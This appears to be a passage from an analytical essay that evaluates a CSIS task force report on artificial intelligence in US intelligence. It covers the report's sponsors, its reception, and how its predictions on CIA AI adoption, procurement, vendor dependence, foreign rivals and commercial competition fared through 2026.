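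The task force also examined customised delivery more closely. It now recognised that officials might use recommendation software to fill their reading with reports that supported their preferred policy, so it wanted analysts to keep control of the selection. A model would also have very little data from which to learn the needs of the most senior readers, because there are so few of them.

Of the changes from Katz's April report for CSIS, the proposals for new organisations look most like a contradiction. Katz had warned against "org chart" solutions, but nine months later the task force proposed an innovation board, a centre for attacking the government's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, a steering committee with the Pentagon, a reserve corps of technologists and possibly a new agency.

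The task force acknowledged changing its mind about open sources. It said it had tried to avoid a "box-moving" exercise but had concluded that the Open Source Center couldn't reach its potential where it was. Katz had warned against box-moving as part of a working hypothesis, which a year of research could reasonably overturn. The commissioners gave a specific reason for the change, and they asked for a study rather than an agency.

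The other new bodies are harder to reconcile with the warning. Most are small, and the task force paired them with practical measures such as training contract officers and giving analysts early versions of software to try. This didn't strictly contradict Katz, who had said only that new organisations wouldn't be enough. But if the main problem is a culture that punishes failure, it isn't obvious how a board that meets four times a year would fix it, and the task force didn't explain why its new bodies would escape the same culture.

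### Interviews, briefings and sponsors

The task force reviewed published work, held three formal meetings and conducted dozens of interviews and briefings with officials, congressional staff, researchers and companies. More than a dozen technology firms briefed it, including Amazon Web Services, Anduril, Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Primer AI. The task force did not test any of the tools it recommended or measure whether they improved an intelligence product.

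Interviews are a reasonable way to learn why a purchase takes so long. One software company told the task force that it had waited ten months after winning a contract before it could start work, and another said that two and a half years had passed between the government stating its needs and the first delivery. These two accounts show how long delays could get, though not how long they typically were. Interviews are much weaker evidence that a product works, especially when they are with the people selling it.

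The final report relies heavily on that kind of evidence in places. Its account of how AI could improve the delivery of intelligence has 17 endnotes, and 11 of them cite companies. Ten cite interviews with unnamed firms, and the other cites a blog post by Primer, which sold software for summarising text. The task force cited the same post twice more, for the ideas that software could summarise reports and write first drafts for analysts. Readers can't tell how many firms the anonymous notes refer to, or whether any of those firms stood to profit from the ideas they were cited to support.

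This makes it more important that the task force's four sponsors were all government suppliers. A sponsor can influence a study without altering its text, by choosing to fund one on how agencies should adopt technology rather than on whether a particular technology is worth adopting. Several of the recommendations, including quicker contracts, more commercial software and fewer restrictions on contact between officers and companies, would clearly help suppliers.

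There is no evidence that the sponsors dictated the task force's conclusions. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had heard similar complaints about delays from officials, so the sponsors had not invented the problem to sell products. Some of the proposals could also be awkward for suppliers, since a forecasting tournament or a simulated attack might show that an expensive product doesn't work. The sponsorship is a reason to trust the task force more on the obstacles, which officials also described, than on the benefits, for which it often relied on companies.

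CSIS described its research as "nonpartisan and nonproprietary" in the July and October briefs. In those briefs and the final report, it also repeated its April disclaimer, which attributed all views to the author or authors. The disclaimer separates CSIS as an institution from the conclusions but leaves the sponsors' role, if any, unexplained. It is also a little unclear whose conclusions they are, because the final report appeared in the task force's name, while Katz's CSIS biography credits him with writing it.

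### Reception

Responses to the April 2020 report are scarce. The Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas, whose director, Stephen Slick, was a member of the task force, posted a short notice that consists mostly of Katz's own introduction and offers no opinion of the report. Sustained criticism is hard to find, perhaps because the report was a short statement of questions that a much longer report replaced within nine months. This doesn't mean that specialists agreed with it.

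The final report attracted more attention, although much of it came from people and organisations connected to the project. CSIS advertised ten speakers for the launch, all of them task force members. The day after the launch, the Intelligence Studies Project's *ISP Participates in Task Force on Technology and Intelligence* (2021) summarised the findings and described Slick's contribution on how digital technology was changing human intelligence, counterintelligence and covert action. Booz Allen praised the report's "practical advice" on a page of its website, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, and disclosed that it had helped pay for the report.

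CSIS had hoped the task force would continue as a community of experts after its first year. But according to CSIS, Katz, like Hicks, left the task force in January 2021, the month it published its conclusions.

*How Does the Intelligence Community Adapt in the Age of AI?*, a 2023 opinion column in the trade publication The Cipher Brief, calls the final report "remarkable" and repeats its finding that a culture resistant to change had blocked progress. The columnist contrasted the intelligence agencies with the Pentagon, which had begun using AI to process military video in 2017, and urged the agencies to start with a large project of their own, using AI to help declassify documents. The columnist was a senior adviser to Palantir, one of the companies that had briefed the task force, and offered no new evidence for the finding about culture.

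## How the report's claims have held up, 2021 to 2026

When Katz wrote, an agency needed a separate model for each job. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, one language model could summarise, translate, search and draft, which made several of Katz's ideas much easier to carry out. The spread of these models also made it harder to tell whether an agency that writes summaries with AI is following Katz's advice or doing what many other large organisations do. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, and deputy director, Michael Ellis, both described the agency's plans in 2026, but press accounts of their speeches mention neither Katz nor the task force.

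### Routine analysis

Katz expected software to take over analysts' daily summaries. The CIA now has a tool for this called OSIRIS. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*, it uses large language models to summarise open-source material, and analysts can ask it questions through a chatbot.

Adoption was slow at first. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a non-profit whose leaders include Eric Schmidt and Robert Work, who had run the AI commission. Its 2024 report, *The Future of Intelligence Analysis*, describes managers who had banned generative AI or severely limited it, for example to summarising documents. Some doubted that the tools added much to the work of highly trained analysts.

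By April 2026 the CIA's leaders sounded much more confident. In a speech covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The number of projects is a poor measure of how much work machines do, since a project could be a program that every analyst uses or a pilot with three users.

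The CIA has disclosed hardly anything about the report except that it exists. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human was involved in writing it, which is a stronger claim than that AI "generated" it, since an analyst could have corrected a generated draft. Neither account names the model, gives the report's subject, length, sources or readers, or says whether anyone checked it before it went out or whether it was right. An intelligence report could be a summary of a week's foreign news or an assessment of whether X intends to seize the islands, and only the second would be surprising for AI to write.

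Ellis's plans go beyond routine work. He said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the CIA's tradecraft standards. Semafor reports that the agency wants these coworkers in all its analytic platforms within two years. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

Ellis also said that the coworkers would not do analysts' thinking for them. This is hard to reconcile with having them draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment. A machine that writes that X will "probably" seize the islands has already proposed an answer to the hardest part of the question. In a 2024 Associated Press interview republished by SecurityWeek, the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, had described a more modest "co-pilot." It would help analysts brainstorm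 and work faster, while people would judge the importance of information and the reliability of its sources.

The evidence supports Katz's claim that machines could do some routine analysis, but it doesn't show whether analysts have gained "strategic bandwidth", the time for harder questions that he predicted. Suppose an assessment takes five days, one for drafting and four for checking sources and getting colleagues to agree. A machine that drafted it instantly would save only one day, and the analyst might spend part of that day checking the draft. Testing the claim would require the CIA to publish how analysts spent their time before and after they got the tools, and whether their judgments improved.

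### Explainability

Katz called machine analysis "unusable" unless analysts could understand its logic and tell when it was valid. This was wrong as a prediction, because the CIA is building language models into its analysts' everyday software, and these models are at least as hard to explain as the image classifiers of 2020. Katz may still have been right that agencies ought not to accept analysis they can't understand.

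Distrust of AI was still present in March 2024, when the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*. Its author, a self-described sceptic, called generative AI applications "brittle, untested, and untrustworthy" and noted that even their designers could not entirely explain them. The author accepted that they might save time but warned that agencies could become too dependent on them. The two concerns are connected, because dependence on a tool is dangerous mainly when the tool is unreliable.

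Excessive trust has become the more pressing problem as models' writing has improved. A confident, orderly draft can seem to reflect knowledge of the country, and an analyst short of time may accept it. A model can also influence an analyst before it produces a draft. If an analyst asks why country X has moved its landing craft, and the model suggests an exercise, a bluff or an invasion, the analyst may never consider that they were moved to avoid a storm. Junior analysts are probably the most exposed. If they take their questions to a chatbot instead of a senior colleague, they may not develop the judgment needed to notice when it is wrong.

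In September 2026 the journal published a piece by Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, that suggests a less absolute standard than Katz's. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes all intelligence as delegation, in which officials rely on agencies to observe and interpret what they can't see for themselves. A president can't inspect an analyst's reasoning, and so relies on the analyst's training and record, and on being able to ask questions. By the same logic, an agency might use a model it can't fully explain if it has tested the model on similar questions and can check the evidence behind each answer. This is feasible for counting ships but much harder for judging intentions, where there are few similar cases to test.

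Agencies could also require analysts to state which parts of an assessment came from a model and to keep the prompts they used. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a July 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, goes further and proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable record of the hypotheses analysts considered and the source biases they weighed. Such a record would make it easier to notice when dozens of reports rely on a source like Curveball. It wouldn't fully satisfy Katz, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer.

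The worry has widened to include overtrust as well as distrust. The journal articles are arguments by individuals and don't establish how analysts behave. An agency could find out by planting errors in AI drafts and counting how many its analysts catch.

### Procurement and organisation

The CIA's own statements are the best evidence that Katz was right about slow procurement. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced a framework to shorten the time between defining a need and getting permission to operate a new system. The framework included central vetting of vendors and faster authorisation of software, which address much the same delays that officials described to the AI commission in 2019.

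In June, Ratcliffe said that the framework had produced nearly 400 acquisitions in a few months, which would previously have taken several years. The aim was to complete most purchases of commercial technology within six months, according to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*. Ratcliffe also promised to standardise data across the CIA, so inconsistent data was evidently still an obstacle too. The figures are encouraging, but they don't show how many of the products officers now use or whether any improved an assessment.

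Ratcliffe also reorganised the agency, despite Katz's warning that new "org charts" don't solve such problems. The Directorate of Digital Innovation became the Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. Offensive cyber work went to a separate mission centre. It is too early to tell whether these changes will help, and it will be hard to separate their effects from those of the changes the CIA made to its purchasing rules the same year.

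The task force's recommendation on open sources made slow progress. In April 2024, Usher, Kurata and colleagues were still urging the government, in *Intelligence Innovation*, to establish a dedicated open-source organisation, with a public-private partnership in the meantime. Their report was also a product of SCSP, whose senior advisers included Robert Cardillo and Amy Zegart, both members of Katz's task force, so it was partly the same people repeating their advice. In 2026 the CIA moved open-source work out of its old digital directorate, though FedScoop didn't report where it went. The move changes an arrangement that the commissioners disliked, but it falls well short of creating a service for every agency.

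There is even less to report on the Intelligence Innovation Board, the proposed forum for officials and industry. Ratcliffe instead announced an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies a single point of contact, and said it had begun to engage with SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Dell. It may do part of the board's job, but only for one agency. The task force had also wanted to double the number of posts for collecting intelligence on foreign technology by 2023. Ellis said in 2026 that the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, which it could have done without adding any posts.

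### Dependence on a few suppliers

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It also aims to protect AI systems from foreign theft and manipulation, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House blamed the Biden administration's policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The memorandum therefore requires agencies to broaden their access to models from several vendors, according to MyChesCo's *Trump Orders Faster AI Deployment Across U.S. Military, Intelligence Agencies*.

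Earlier in the year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to relax its limits on using them for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated its products a "supply chain risk", and Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic had begun a legal challenge by April, Defense One reported. Ellis didn't name the company but said the CIA could not allow "the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI.

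Katz had encouraged agencies to leave some investments to industry, and he complained that contracting was slow and inflexible. The dispute exposed a different risk, that a supplier and the government might disagree about what a tool is for. Having several suppliers helps only if an agency can move its work between models without much loss and the other suppliers don't impose similar terms. The time agencies took to replace Anthropic's tools, and the work that suffered in the meantime, would be a fair measure of how dependent they were.

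The June memorandum may also create some of the instability it is supposed to prevent. It directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A political dispute could therefore force an agency to give up a good tool it wants to keep. The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

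In August, the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The NSA had a key role in the government's new programme for testing models, but the programme was voluntary and the official didn't say which companies had joined, so the remark doesn't show that the agency has this access. The remark is also in some tension with an order to stop using one company's tools, although testing a model is different from relying on it.

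### Rivals

Katz warned that surveillance abroad would make it much harder for American officers to meet their agents. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* agrees, and describes how a foreign service could use facial recognition to trace a suspected officer's movements over ten years from a single picture. One of its examples is the 2010 killing of a Hamas member in Dubai, after which investigators used camera footage and travel and phone records to identify the Israeli operatives within a month. The case shows that the danger was real before Katz wrote, but not how much AI has since added to it. *Espionage in Our AI Future*, published in the CIA's journal in March 2026, also expects AI to make officers' work harder, but argues that AI surveillance has limits. It adds that fabricators may use AI, much as Katz had feared.

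Katz also expected AI-assisted cyberattacks on the agencies. In November 2026 officials disclosed a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open-source material, which affected the CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. According to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a republished New York Times story, people familiar with the case believed the hackers had used an AI hacking tool, but investigators did not know who the hackers were. Associated Press' *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source* (2026) also did not identify the culprit or the lost information.

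Some early signs pointed to China, including the tool, which a Chinese engineer had released. But the tool was available to anyone from July onward, and researchers had linked it to scores of attacks on businesses, so its use is weak evidence of who was responsible. The breach therefore gives some support to Katz's warning about AI-assisted attacks, but does not show that a rival state carried one out.

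The harm seems to have been modest. A source told Starks (*Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, 2026) that the exposure was limited and no classified networks were involved. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress pointed out that such a system can still reveal what analysts are searching for. In the islands example, anyone might be able to buy the satellite pictures, but X would learn a great deal from discovering that the CIA had started buying pictures of one port.

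Katz's broadest claim was that China had a "structural advantage" because its government could direct civilian technology into intelligence work. That advantage had not given China the best AI by December 2026, when American companies still made the strongest public models and the leading openly released Chinese models were some months behind.

This is weaker evidence against Katz than it looks, because he wrote about how quickly a state could put technology to use. To use AI, a spy agency needs data, computing power, trained staff and permission to connect a model to its secret files. A Chinese service with a six-month-old model running on all its intercepts could easily get more from AI than an American agency still waiting for approval to install a better one. Neither country publishes enough about its agencies' work for anyone to compare them.

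The Anthropic dispute gives Katz's argument some support. Anthropic was free to refuse the American government's terms, although the government could then stop buying from it. Chinese firms probably have less freedom to refuse. But a state that can compel a company to cooperate still has to get its intelligence officers to use the product, and nothing disclosed in 2026 shows that Chinese agencies are better at this than American ones.

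### Commercial competition

Katz feared that good commercial imagery and analysis might lead policymakers to question the need for expensive intelligence agencies. During recent conflicts, policymakers used commercial satellite images, social media and public telemetry in near real time, according to The Cipher Brief's article on speeding up intelligence. So an official worried about the islands might see X's ships leave port before an agency has written anything.

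Much of this information supplements the agencies' work. The system breached in November existed to analyse public and commercial material, which agencies combine with their secret sources. Private companies often sell to the agencies as well as compete with them. If a satellite company sells the same picture to the CIA and a newspaper, the CIA loses its monopoly on the picture but may still have the only intercepted call that explains it.

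Analysis is more exposed to competition than collection is, because a policymaker can now ask a chatbot for an assessment. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article from May 2026, assumes that decision-makers can already get AI-generated insights whenever they want, and argues that the agencies should offer more rigorous methods than competitors working for speed and profit. Greater rigor would be an advantage if officials could recognize it, but an official with ten minutes before a meeting may prefer a quick answer to a rigorous one that arrives the next day.

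Warnings that US intelligence or its written products will become obsolete are common, but there is little evidence that either is being displaced. *An Approach Agile Analysis* (2023), in the CIA's journal, said that customers wanted different products, that competitors were providing them, and that written papers would soon be obsolete. In September 2026, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warned in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the whole intelligence community risked becoming obsolete "before it knows it". Between the two articles, the CIA kept writing reports and started using AI to produce them.

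Ratcliffe cited the CIA's part in finding an American pilot whose aircraft had come down in Iran as an example of what private companies could not do, saying "only the CIA could" have carried out the search. The claim is plausible, but it concerns an urgent operation, whereas Katz expected competition in strategic analysis. Stronger evidence about that competition would come from officials who had replaced an agency's product with a commercial one, or from a blind comparison of the two by readers.
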